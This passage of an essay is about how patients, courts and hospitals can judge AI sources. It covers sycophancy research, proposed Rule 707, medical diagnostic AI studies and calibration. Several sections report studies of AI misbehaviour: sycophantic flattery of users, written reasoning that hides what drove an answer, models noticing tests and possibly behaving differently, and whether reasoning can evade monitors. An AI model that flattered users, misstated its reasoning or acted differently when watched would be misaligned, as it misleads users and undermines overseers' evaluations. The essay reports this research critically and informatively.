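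Another reader objected to the statement that no mind behind the text is carrying out investigations. This reader said that GPT-5, given a hard enough task, writes code, corrects itself and looks up what it needs. TsviBT answered that "investigations" meant those that end in interesting new concepts, which is a much narrower claim. The broader claim is hard to defend now that agents run experiments and report the results. A third reader thought the norm needed no theory of LLMs, because passing off a ghostwriter's expansion of a rough draft would be just as objectionable. That problem used to be uncommon because ghostwriters cost too much.

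That third reply seems right, and it also shows the limits of the essay's argument. The essay makes a good case against posting a chatbot's answer under one's own name. But a patient who types her question into a chatbot knows what wrote the answer, and she can ask as many follow-up questions as she likes. Her case leaves open what keeps the answers honest.

### What shapes a chatbot's claims

Hume thought that people tell the truth partly because they would be ashamed to be caught in a falsehood. A chatbot's maker may lose customers over false answers, but this can affect what the chatbot says only if the maker changes the training or the product.

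In one common method of training chatbots, people pick which of two answers they prefer. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the chatbot to give answers that this model scores highly. This rewards truth only as far as the raters can recognise it. For some tasks, developers can instead use an automatic check, such as running code to see whether it works. The reward then follows correctness much more closely, but there is no such quick check for advice about a mole.

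Raters like to hear that they are right, so this kind of training can produce sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues found it in all five of the AI assistants they tested. The assistants often abandoned a correct answer when the user merely asked whether they were sure. The team also found that, in the human comparisons developers train on, agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred.

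In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days of releasing it because the update praised users lavishly, whatever they proposed. The company later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues compared 11 models with human advisers in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). The models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model came away more convinced they were in the right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers as better and trusted it more.

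The study is about quarrels, so it doesn't measure how often a chatbot will agree with a patient that her mole is harmless. But the last finding is a problem for anyone who judges a source by how satisfied they are with it. It is also a problem for developers, whose ratings may fall if they remove the flattery. A patient can protect herself a little by leaving her hopes out of the question, for example by asking "What could this be?" instead of "This is harmless, isn't it?"

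### A rule of evidence for machines

Courts have long had a method for dealing with sources that hearers can't judge. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an American federal judge must find it more likely than not that an expert's opinion will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and reliably applies them to the case. If the judge lets the expert testify, the other side can cross-examine her.

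The method assumes there is an expert. Suppose the patient sues her dermatologist, and her lawyer wants the jury to know that a classifier scored the photograph as a probable melanoma. If a medical expert relies on that score, Rule 702 covers it. The lawyer might instead call the clinic's receptionist, who uploaded the photograph and printed the result. Judge Jesse Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) gives the similar example of a facial recognition match that comes in through a witness who merely "pressed the button". Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply to such a witness. The committee thought the rule against hearsay probably doesn't apply either, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

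The committee responded by proposing a new Rule 707. As the law firm Proskauer recounts in *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish a draft, with the Justice Department dissenting, and the public could comment from August 2025 to February 2026. Under the draft, "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert would have to meet the four requirements of Rule 702 if the same content would count as expert testimony coming from a witness. The draft exempted the output of "simple scientific instruments".

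Supporters thought the proposed rule closed a loophole. The American College of Trial Lawyers, in *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*, argued that AI outputs often serve the same function as expert testimony, and that parties shouldn't be able to use them to avoid the safeguards for human experts. Opponents had different objections. The American Bar Association called the rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) liked the aim but predicted that the text would encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence, presumably because a rule for AI evidence without an expert would seem to invite parties to do without one. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, answered that concern by saying that "the status quo already allows this," as quoted in Law360's *Key Details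 To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

Most commenters found the term "machine-generated" too broad, and Roth suggested "computer-generated conclusions" instead. In testimony collected for a January hearing (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026), one witness complained that the draft forced judges to translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" into the world of models and algorithms. A few commenters said that no problem existed yet and the committee should wait. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, among others, replied that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

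The disagreement most relevant to the testimony gap was whether courts should ever admit AI evidence without an expert to lay the groundwork. Some commenters wanted an expert every time, while others thought unbiased validation tests could show that a system was reliable without one. The committee's May 2026 redraft, which Furman sets out in full, ordinarily requires the party offering the evidence to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, but lets the judge accept other proof "in exceptional circumstances". The committee's explanatory note mentions convincing validation tests and objective studies that show a low error rate.

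The note also gives judges a list of things to look into, and most of them would serve a hospital or a patient just as well:

- whether the training data represent the population in the case at hand
- whether anyone has validated the system in sufficiently similar circumstances
- what records the system keeps, and whether others can reproduce or audit the output
- whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested it, and whether they and the opposing party can get access to it
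- whether the opposing party has received enough information about how and why it works

The committee says that when nobody can explain a system, a judge should usually find that its method hasn't been shown to be reliable. The party offering the evidence can still overcome this by having an expert describe how the developers trained the system and by proving, for instance through validation studies, that it seldom errs. This is close to what Sparrow and Flenady conceded, since both positions let measured reliability replace an explanation, provided that a qualified person presents the measurements and answers for them.

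Under the redraft, the expert may be needed only to persuade the judge, so the jury could see the printout with no expert on the stand. The committee admits that "the inability to cross-examine is a concern". It suggests that opponents challenge the output with data, their own experts or the system's inconsistent answers, and that judges warn jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable because a machine produced it. In *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, the business lawyers' group LCJ asks whether anyone can meaningfully test such evidence at trial without a sponsoring expert to question.

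Questioning human experts about their tools can damage their testimony. In *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial*, CBS News describes an expert in a multimillion-dollar lawsuit who used ChatGPT to help create his report. If his side could have given the jury ChatGPT's text without an expert, the opposing lawyers would have had nobody to question about it.

The redraft may never take effect. In May 2026 the committee decided not to put it out for comment until specialists in AI and law had examined it that autumn. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated that any version was then more than three years from taking effect. The committee scheduled its next meeting for 15 October 2026 and planned a symposium that month on whether the rule is necessary. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials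 as "inching toward mothballing" the project, amid concerns about the burden on litigators and how to define AI. The redraft's definition does look very wide, as it covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set, which might include a spreadsheet that forecasts sales.

### The hearsay alternative

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, would fill the same gap differently. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) includes the abstract of his forthcoming article, in which he observes that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the perpetrator. If a neighbour had told the officer the same thing, the hearsay rule would generally keep it out. Bellin proposes widening the definition of hearsay to cover statements by AI. Some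 of these statements would still be admissible, since hearsay law has many exceptions.

The committee and Bellin agree that nobody can cross-examine an AI system, but they draw opposite conclusions. The committee sees this as a reason to think that hearsay law doesn't fit. Under Rule 707, courts treat the output as an expert's opinion and examine the method behind it. Bellin thinks the lack of cross-examination makes the system resemble an absent witness, whose words courts exclude unless there is some special reason to admit them, so Bellin's proposal treats the output as an out-of-court statement.

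His approach would deal quickly with the officer and ChatGPT. It is less clear how it would treat the receptionist and the classifier, because a probability score may not be a statement. Several of the exceptions could also cause trouble because they rest on ideas about human motives. For example, courts admit a remark that harms the speaker's own interests because people seldom invent such remarks, but a chatbot has no such interests. The exception for routine business records may apply better to AI, because it depends on regular practice and the absence of signs of untrustworthiness. Bellin finds the framework "surprisingly well-suited" to sorting good AI evidence from bad, but the exceptions based on human motives would need a new rationale.

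### Whether a system's own explanations can stand in

Chatbots may not solve this problem, but unlike a parrot or a skin classifier, they can keep answering questions about a diagnosis. Many current models also write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. If that reasoning shows why the model reached its conclusion, a lawyer or a patient could look for flaws in it.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave two models multiple-choice questions, preceded by worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models began to favour (A) even when it was wrong. In another version, the user suggested a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% across 13 kinds of task. The models' written explanations hardly ever mentioned the pattern or the suggestion, and instead offered plausible arguments for the wrong answer.

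In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on models built to reason at length. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so jurors who take detail as a sign of candour could be misled.

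Developers have since replaced these models, and the tests used hints that a model could follow without much thought. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that when a task is too hard for a model to solve without working it out in writing, the writing has to contain the steps that matter. The models they tested had difficulty hiding what they were doing. A long calculation of a drug dose may therefore show how a model reached its answer more reliably than a fluent explanation of why a mole looks benign.

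People are unreliable about their own reasons too. In a 1977 experiment, Nisbett and Wilson asked shoppers to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, then explained their choice by its quality. Cross-examination relies partly on the penalty for lying under oath, which a chatbot doesn't face, and partly on checking one answer against another, so it doesn't require witnesses to have perfect insight into themselves.

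Checking answers against each other is easier with a chatbot than with a person. A lawyer can't erase an expert witness's memory and question her again without mentioning who is paying her. With a chatbot, anyone can ask the same question a hundred times in fresh conversations and change one detail, such as whether the patient says she is worried. If that changes the diagnosis, the tester has found an influence that the chatbot's written reasoning may never have mentioned. Challenging the chatbot directly is much less informative, because sycophancy may make it back down whether or not it was right.

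### Accuracy against explanation in medicine

The philosopher Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that when medical knowledge of causes is patchy, we should care more about careful tests of a system's accuracy than about whether anyone can explain it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it works, and lithium has steadied patients' moods for decades although its mechanism remains uncertain. Medicine has also adopted treatments that had an appealing explanation but turned out to be useless or harmful.

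Of 50 melanomas, an opaque classifier with a sensitivity of 96% would miss two, and an explainable one with a sensitivity of 90% would miss five. Requiring explanations would then mean missing three more cancers, unless the explanations help doctors catch the program's mistakes. If dermatologists who read the explainable classifier's reasons catch four of the five melanomas it missed, only one goes undetected, compared with two for the opaque classifier.

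Critics make two objections to the argument. Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, denies that choosing an interpretable model usually means losing accuracy. She argues that models simple enough to read often do as well as opaque ones on well-organised data such as medical histories. The case is harder to make for photographs. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (2024), accept for argument's sake that interpretable models are less accurate, but claim that they may still be worth choosing. A classifier helps patients only through what doctors and patients do with its output, and they may use a classifier badly, or not at all, if they can't understand it. That is partly a prediction about behaviour, and trials could test it.

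The critics' best example is a pneumonia project described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015). Researchers had trained several models to predict which patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could send the others home. One model, made of readable rules, had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Asthmatics in the records did die less often, because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent some of its most vulnerable patients home. The project's neural network was more accurate, but the researchers gave it up because they couldn't tell what similar rules it might have learned.

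London's defenders can reply that the network had passed the wrong test. It had predicted deaths in old records, but nobody had tried using it to decide which patients to send home. Doctors accepted aspirin and lithium because of what happened to patients who took them, and on London's principle a classifier should have to meet the same standard. This is a good reply, but it requires far more evidence than most accuracy figures provide. The comparison with drugs is also imperfect because aspirin is the same molecule it was a century ago, whereas a company can change its classifier overnight. After such a change, the patient depends on someone at the company to tell her doctor that the version in the clinic is no longer the one that passed the trial.

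## Credentials, track records and claims to outperform experts

Most patients accept their dermatologist's certificate without asking how well the dermatologist did in medical exams, even though those exams tested only a small part of the job. The skin classifier's maker can offer only test scores, perhaps with a claim that the program outperforms dermatologists, and the patient has to decide how much weight to give those scores.

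### What an exam pass is worth

A licensing exam may contain only a few hundred of the many thousands of questions that examiners could have written, and it can't test most of the job. It still works fairly well because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who can explain why a patient's potassium is high can almost certainly also notice that two charts belong to different people. Examiners don't test the second skill because hardly anyone who lacks it reaches the exam. Candidates have also spent years working under supervision on hospital wards, where they learned a great deal that no exam covers.

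When someone infers from a doctor's exam pass that the doctor can do the rest of the job, they rely on long experience of which skills go together in people. That experience doesn't cover language models. A model can learn from text to answer exam questions without ever having to decide what to ask a patient next.

In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, the first paper on Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) object that most medical tests of AI provide all the findings at once, which can hide bad habits such as settling on a diagnosis too early or ordering every available medical test. They also describe the multiple-choice tests as saturated, meaning that the leading models score too close to the top to be told apart. On their own test, where a model had to ask for each finding, GPT-4o got 49% of the diagnoses right and a later OpenAI model,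 o3, got 79%.

One of their cases shows the kind of skill an exam can miss. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 focused on the side effects of antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and got the diagnosis wrong. When o3 ran inside MAI-DxO, which prompted it to keep a list of rival explanations, it asked about hand sanitiser and the patient admitted drinking it. Yesil Science's *Medical AI fails at real-world clinical reasoning* (2026) describes a similar pattern on a newer benchmark, where medical AI did very well on multiple-choice questions but poorly on real patient cases.

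Passing an exam is good evidence that a model can answer similar questions, and failing one would be a good reason to avoid the model. But a hospital that wants to rely on the model for anything else needs to test skills it would take for granted in a doctor.

Leaked questions can also inflate a model's score. Suppose a model would get 70% of fresh questions right, but has memorised the answers to 40 of an exam's 200 questions from its training text. It will score 76%. Testers can guard against this by using material published after the model's training data ends. Nori and colleagues held back the 56 most recent of their 304 cases, most of them published after the training data of the models they tested ended, and MAI-DxO did about as well on these as on the rest. That is strong evidence against memorisation in those models. Testers need newer cases for newer models, because a case that was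 fresh in 2025 may be in the training data of a model built in 2026.

### How much a clean record proves

A track record avoids some of these problems because it comes from the job itself. Suppose the classifier has cleared 300 moles and biopsies have shown that all 300 were harmless. If its true error rate on such verdicts is p and the cases are independent, the probability of n verdicts without an error is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually take as the upper bound the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

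(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 in the bound 3/n appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. For 300 error-free cases, the bound is 1%. A classifier with a 1% error rate would make no errors in 300 cases about once in 20 attempts, so the record is strong evidence against error rates above 1%. It does little to distinguish a rate of 0.3% from zero. Ruling out rates above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 error-free cases, and a single error raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

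This makes some perfect scores look less impressive. Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026), in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, tested MIRA, an AI agent that takes histories, orders tests and prescribes drugs within a simulated hospital records system. A doctor who checked its prescriptions for 56 patients found no serious drug interactions, but the true rate could still be about 5% of patients. In another experiment, MIRA admitted all 38 patients who needed a hospital bed, but its true miss rate for such patients could still be nearly 8%.

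The rule also assumes that the cases are independent. In the MIRA study, a second AI program played the patients, and Ferber and colleagues checked whether it ever gave away the diagnosis. They found no leaks in 933 conversations and put the upper limit on the leak rate at 0.4%. But the conversations came from 311 patients' records, each used three times. If leaks depend mainly on what is in the record, the effective number of cases is closer to 311 and the upper limit is closer to 1%. The same caution applies to any widely used program, because a million verdicts may cover far fewer distinct situations, and the program is likely to repeat a mistake whenever the same sort of case comes up.

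Small samples can hide a weakness as well as exaggerate a strength. When Ferber and colleagues changed the patient's sex in 80 cases, MIRA's accuracy fell by 10 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 2.5 to 17.5. The drop was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for making six such comparisons, and they concluded that MIRA's performance was stable. That conclusion is too strong, because the results are compatible with a loss of 17 points.

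A hearer also needs to know how many attempts lie behind a published result. If a company tests 20 versions on 300 cases each, and every version has a true error rate of 1%, on average one version will make no errors. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Fortune (2026) that AI companies can quickly re-run evaluations under different conditions to get better scores, a practice known as "benchmaxxing". They also criticised the system card (the technical report that accompanies a model) for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The card didn't give the number of test items in OpenAI's in-house test of hallucinations, or made-up facts. Without that number, readers can't tell how much a low error rate proves.

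### When the record stops applying

When a company replaces a program that has a track record, the new version can score higher overall and still get cases wrong that the old one got right. Suppose the old version of a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 cases right and the new one gets 920. The new version may have corrected 50 of the old mistakes while making 30 new ones. Doctors who had learned when to distrust the old version would not know to expect those 30 mistakes.

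MAI-DxO is especially exposed to this problem because it is a set of instructions that can run on many companies' models. Nori and colleagues present this as an advantage, since hospitals wouldn't have to depend on one model. But according to IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report on the newer version of the study, much of the improvement in diagnosis came from better underlying models, and GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 performed best. When that study appeared in October 2026, OpenAI had already published GPT-6 Astra's system card. A hospital that switched to the newer model would probably do at least as well, but the published results wouldn't show that.

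The hospital can run the new version on the same 1,000 cases and check every answer that has changed. If a company has done this and published the results, the old record remains useful as a baseline. Otherwise, the hearer has little more to rely on than the company's general reputation.

A track record is also weaker evidence when people use a program in a new way, even if the program stays the same. The patient may photograph her mole with a phone when the classifier was tested on photographs from a clinic, which is an example of distribution shift. Or her doctor may ask it a different question, such as which treatment to choose. A high score for naming diseases supports belief in its diagnosis but is little evidence that it should choose the treatment.

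The record may also mislead if the system can tell when it is being tested. A model's written reasoning sometimes includes remarks about the test itself. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed awareness of being tested in about 13% of transcripts from an automated assessment, especially when the scenario was strange. Anthropic took this as a sign that it needed more realistic scenarios.

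The evaluation group Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for an earlier GPT-5.5 model, Forkast reports. The lower figure isn't necessarily an improvement, since, as Apollo pointed out, the newer model might be less aware of tests or just less open about noticing them.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on what the company calls verbalized metagaming, in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or rewarded. In an update six days after publication, OpenAI added that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". It told readers to weigh the results that showed no failures alongside the findings on test awareness and the limits of its monitoring. The 3/n rule can't account for test awareness. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, more test cases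 give a more precise estimate of its failure rate in tests, which may differ from its rate in ordinary use.

These findings come mostly from tests of whether a model behaves safely, and it isn't obvious why a model would diagnose moles less accurately when it thinks nobody is checking. But it could still do worse in practice than in tests without any attempt to deceive. If a model recognises the style of a published medical puzzle, guessing a rare disease will often be right, because such puzzles usually have rare answers. In an ordinary clinic, the same guess would usually be wrong. Human doctors also guess rare diseases when they know they are reading a puzzle. The best remedy is to record the system's answers on ordinary patients before anyone acts on them, then score them against what later turns out to be true.

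### Learning more than the labellers know

A classifier can outperform dermatologists if it is trained on photographs labelled with biopsy results rather than dermatologists' opinions. It then learns from what each mole turned out to be and can pick up signs that no dermatologist knows about. In 2018, for example, researchers at Google trained a program to tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which eye doctors can't do. The researchers needed no expert opinion on the photographs because they already knew each patient's sex.

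A program trained on labels based on opinion can also outperform the people who gave them. Suppose each dermatologist is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote of three is right about 90% of the time, and a majority vote of five about 94%. A program that learns from the pooled votes could do better than any of the voters. The program won't do better if the dermatologists all make the same mistake, because adding more votes would only make the wrong label look more certain.

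Automatic checks, like those developers use for code, can remove the need for human labels. A program that searches for mathematical proofs can learn from the attempts that pass a proof checker, and it may find proofs that none of its developers could have found.

The reference standard matters just as much when testers score the finished program. Suppose that a panel of experts is right about 90% of moles, that a program is right about 95%, and that their mistakes are unrelated. If the testers use the panel's verdicts as the reference standard, the program scores 86%, because it agrees with the panel only when both are right (85.5% of moles) or both are wrong (0.5%). A doctor who trained under the panel and shares all its opinions scores 100%, so the test ranks the doctor above the program even though the doctor is right about only 90% of moles.

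Testers who know less than the program can still grade it if they have biopsy results or another outcome to check against, because a grader who has the answer doesn't need to be able to solve the case. If they have only expert opinions, they can give the cases where the program and the original panel disagreed to new experts, without revealing which answer came from the program. They should also include some cases where the program and the panel agreed, since both may have been wrong.

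### Microsoft's MAI-DxO

What "outperforms experts" means depends on which experts took part, what tools they had, which cases they saw and what counted as the right answer. The results for MAI-DxO published in *Science* on 22 October 2026 are among the most striking so far, and the paper's details cover most of these points.

Nori and colleagues turned 304 diagnostic cases, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* between 2017 and 2025, into an interactive test. The doctor or program starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests before committing to one diagnosis. An AI gatekeeper holds the case file and gives out only the findings requested. If someone orders a test that the real patient never had, the gatekeeper invents a plausible result, because answering "not available" would hint that the line of inquiry was wrong. Another AI then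 grades the diagnosis against the published one.

MAI-DxO has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, another picks tests to distinguish between them, and a third argues against the leading diagnosis. The fourth monitors costs, and the fifth checks the panel's work for consistency.

ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) reports that, in the *Science* paper, MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83.2% of the cases, while generalist doctors who could consult reference materials correctly diagnosed 36.1%. With 304 cases, chance could move the system's score by only about four points either way, which is too little to explain the gap.

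The system's lead over doctors depended heavily on whether the doctors could look things up. In the 2025 paper, Nori and colleagues didn't let the 21 doctors use references, partly because the answers to the puzzles are online. Those doctors averaged 20%, and the best of them scored 41%. The claim that MAI-DxO was four times as accurate as doctors is based on that average. In the newer study, doctors scored 22% without references and 36% with them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). When doctors could use books and websites, as they do at work, the system was about 2.3 times as accurate as they were.

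Neither study included specialists. Of the 21 doctors in the first, 17 worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. A primary care doctor who suspected a rare cancer would normally refer the patient to an oncologist, but the test required generalists to make such diagnoses themselves. Other doctors had solved these cases, since the answer key consists of the diagnoses the journal published. Those doctors had the real patient and probably far more time than the generalists, who spent an average of 12 minutes on each case. MAI-DxO has beaten individual generalists, but nobody has compared it with a hospital team.

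The use of an AI grader seems a smaller worry. Nori and colleagues had doctors re-grade 112 of the diagnoses, and the doctors disagreed with the AI on only five. In four of those, they thought the grader had been too strict.

The choice of cases is a more serious limitation. None of the 304 patients was healthy or had a trivial illness, so the first paper couldn't measure how often MAI-DxO diagnoses a disease the patient doesn't have. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 people who visit a primary care clinic have a rare and serious illness. At the published accuracy, the system would identify about 17 of them. If it also gave a serious diagnosis to 5% of the other 980, it would make 49 false diagnoses, and only about a quarter of its serious diagnoses would be right.

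The *Science* paper partly answers this with 325 emergency department records of more typical cases. MAI-DxO diagnosed 80.3% of these correctly and the doctors 46.8%. So the advantage isn't confined to puzzles, although it shrank from 47 percentage points to 34. EconoTimes notes that the simulations can't show whether patients would receive better treatment. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and doctors will assess the same patients separately.

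It is also unclear how much the panel of five contributed to the result. In the 2025 study, o3 scored 78.6% on its own and 81.9% as a panel, a difference that could be due to chance, though the panel spent much less on tests. Weaker models improved more when run as a panel.

A patient whose illness has baffled her family doctor therefore has good reason to take a suggestion from MAI-DxO seriously and to ask for a test to confirm it. The patient with the mole has much less reason, because the study didn't measure how well the system judges photographs of skin or reassures people who are well.

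Another study in *Science*, from April 2026, came closer to ordinary practice by testing an OpenAI reasoning model on records of actual emergency patients at Beth Israel, at several points between arrival and admission. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that the model matched and often outperformed doctors. The medical reference service epocrates, in *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), advised doctors to treat such models as a second opinion until researchers have tested them on patients whose outcomes are not yet known.

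### MIRA and its referees

MIRA had a smaller lead over stronger opponents. Ferber and colleagues ran the agent on 574 emergency cases from MIMIC-IV, a large collection of hospital records, and it reached the recorded diagnosis in 88.9%. They also tested two groups of doctors on 311 of these cases under the same conditions. On those cases, MIRA scored 87.8%, four board-certified doctors scored 78.1%, and a group of four residents and two board-certified doctors scored 71.1%.

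An earlier version of the paper compared the agent only with the less experienced group. Its referees, whose reports *Nature* published in the *Peer Review File*, objected that six doctors, most of them still in training, couldn't represent "human physicians". The published paper adds the four board-certified doctors, and the agent's lead over them is about 10 points, compared with 17 over the other six. None of the ten is a specialist in emergency medicine, which Germany, where the study took place, doesn't recognise as a separate specialty.

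Four doctors is still a very small sample. The difference is statistically significant, but the calculation treats the 311 cases as the sample. It shows that MIRA would probably beat these four doctors on more cases of the same kind, but not how it would do against four others. The best doctor in the first MAI-DxO study scored twice the average, so the choice of doctors can matter a great deal. AMIE, Google's conversational medical system, was compared with 21 primary care doctors in a companion study described in Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management*. That is a better sample, although the doctors were again generalists.

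One referee found a scoring rule that distorted the comparison between the agent and doctors. In the early version, the agent scored 94.6% for continuing patients' existing medicines and the doctors scored 5.1%. The agent was instructed to list every drug, while doctors commonly wrote "continue home meds", a sensible shorthand that the scoring counted as zero matches. The referee also worried that the AI graders might favour the agent's style because they came from the same model family.

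The referees also questioned the reference standard. MIRA had to match the discharge diagnosis, which hospital staff may have reached using information that nobody had in the emergency department. Both MIRA and the doctors did relatively badly on pneumonia and urinary infections. Those diseases may be harder to diagnose, or their recorded diagnoses may be less reliable, but we can't tell which from the scores.

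All the patients had one of eight diseases and needed hospital admission, and the researchers excluded those whose diagnosis was ambiguous. In *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine*, the cardiologist Eric Topol similarly criticizes the "clean" data in the MIRA and AMIE studies, since doctors usually work with incomplete and conflicting information. Ferber and colleagues themselves say MIRA's score may be an upper bound, because they can't rule out that the underlying model saw MIMIC-IV in training.

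Despite these reservations, the MIRA study is good evidence that an AI agent can match competent doctors at recognising eight common emergencies from written records. It is weaker evidence about how an agent would perform in a waiting room, because the study excluded ambiguous patients.

### Credentials for AI systems

Exam passes and published comparisons leave many questions open, and an independent body could try to answer them on the hearer's behalf, as medical boards do for doctors. Such a body might use the Google DeepMind framework in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, where Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue that an AI agent deserves trust as a source of knowledge only if it shows competence, falsifiability and what they call epistemic virtue.

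For competence, they want agreed thresholds in each field before developers release a system widely. They also want experts to supervise the tests and try to make the system fail. The system should be able to tell established facts from inference, opinion and speculation, which current models often confuse. Its knowledge has to stay accurate as the facts change, so a single exam on fixed questions isn't enough. These requirements fit the evidence from MAI-DxO and MIRA well. Setting the thresholds is the difficult part, because a score of 80% means little until someone has specified the cases and the answer key.

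Marchal and colleagues recognise that accuracy is hard to score once a system knows more than its examiners. They propose that examiners then assess its process instead, including whether the reasoning is plausible, testable and consistent. Testability is the most useful of these because it leads back to outcomes that anyone can check. Judging plausibility could do harm, since examiners who know less than the system might reject a correct answer because it surprised them.

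Marchal and colleagues use "falsifiability" to mean that users can find out how a claim might be wrong. The agent should be able to supply an audit trail that sets out its evidence, the tools it used, how it weighed conflicting findings and what would overturn its conclusion. An examiner can already check part of this, for example by using the computer's logs to see whether the agent opened a scan it claims to have consulted. The agent's account of how it weighed the evidence is harder to check, and they cite a finding by Turpin and colleagues that such accounts can mislead.

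Epistemic virtue covers truthfulness, honesty about the limits of one's knowledge and willingness to revise beliefs. The framework judges these by behaviour, so examiners needn't decide whether a program can really be humble. They could count how often it admits that it doesn't know, or how often it abandons a correct answer under pressure. But test awareness is most damaging here, because a model that recognises an honesty test may behave honestly only during the test. Medical boards have the same problem with doctors, and learn about their character mainly from years of supervised work and from complaints. A body that certified AI systems would need something similar, such as random checks on answers given to real patients.

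A useful certificate for the skin classifier would list the exact version, the kinds of photographs and patients covered, the number of test cases, and the reference standard. If it certified that the classifier outperforms dermatologists, it would also describe those dermatologists and what they were allowed to consult. The examiner should have no stake in the result, so Google DeepMind could not certify Google's systems. The examiner should also keep its test cases secret so that they don't end up in training data.

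The certificate would lapse whenever the company changed the program. That rule would be absurd for doctors, but an examiner could test a new version on 3,000 fresh cases in a day, if it could afford to keep collecting them. Where cases are scarce, regulators can let a system build a track record under supervision that they relax in stages, as Utah has begun to do with AI prescribing.

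## Calibration: whether stated confidence matches accuracy

A track record gives a source's average accuracy, but the patient with the mole wants to know how likely this particular verdict is to be right. Many systems offer an estimate. The skin classifier might put the probability of melanoma at 30%, and a chatbot, if she asks, may say it is 90% sure the mole is harmless. She can take such figures at face value only if they match how often the source is right.

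### Measuring calibration

A source is calibrated if, among the claims it makes with confidence p, a share p is true. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, write the condition as a conditional probability:

P(the answer is correct | stated confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when she puts the chance of rain at 30%, and likewise for every other figure she uses. The statistician A. P. Dawid introduced this requirement in 1982. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) contrast it with a weaker one, that her average forecast should match the overall share of rainy days. She could meet the weaker requirement even if her forecasts were far too high all summer and far too low all winter.

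Real sources are never perfectly calibrated, so researchers measure how far off they are. The commonest measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the claims into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = sum over groups of (share of claims in the group) × |accuracy − confidence|

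Suppose a source makes 100 claims at 90% confidence, of which 70 are right, and 100 claims at 60%, of which 60 are right. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.20 in the first group and matches it in the second. Each group holds half the claims, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10. All the calibration error comes from the 90% claims, which a hearer is more likely to act on, but the ECE doesn't show this.

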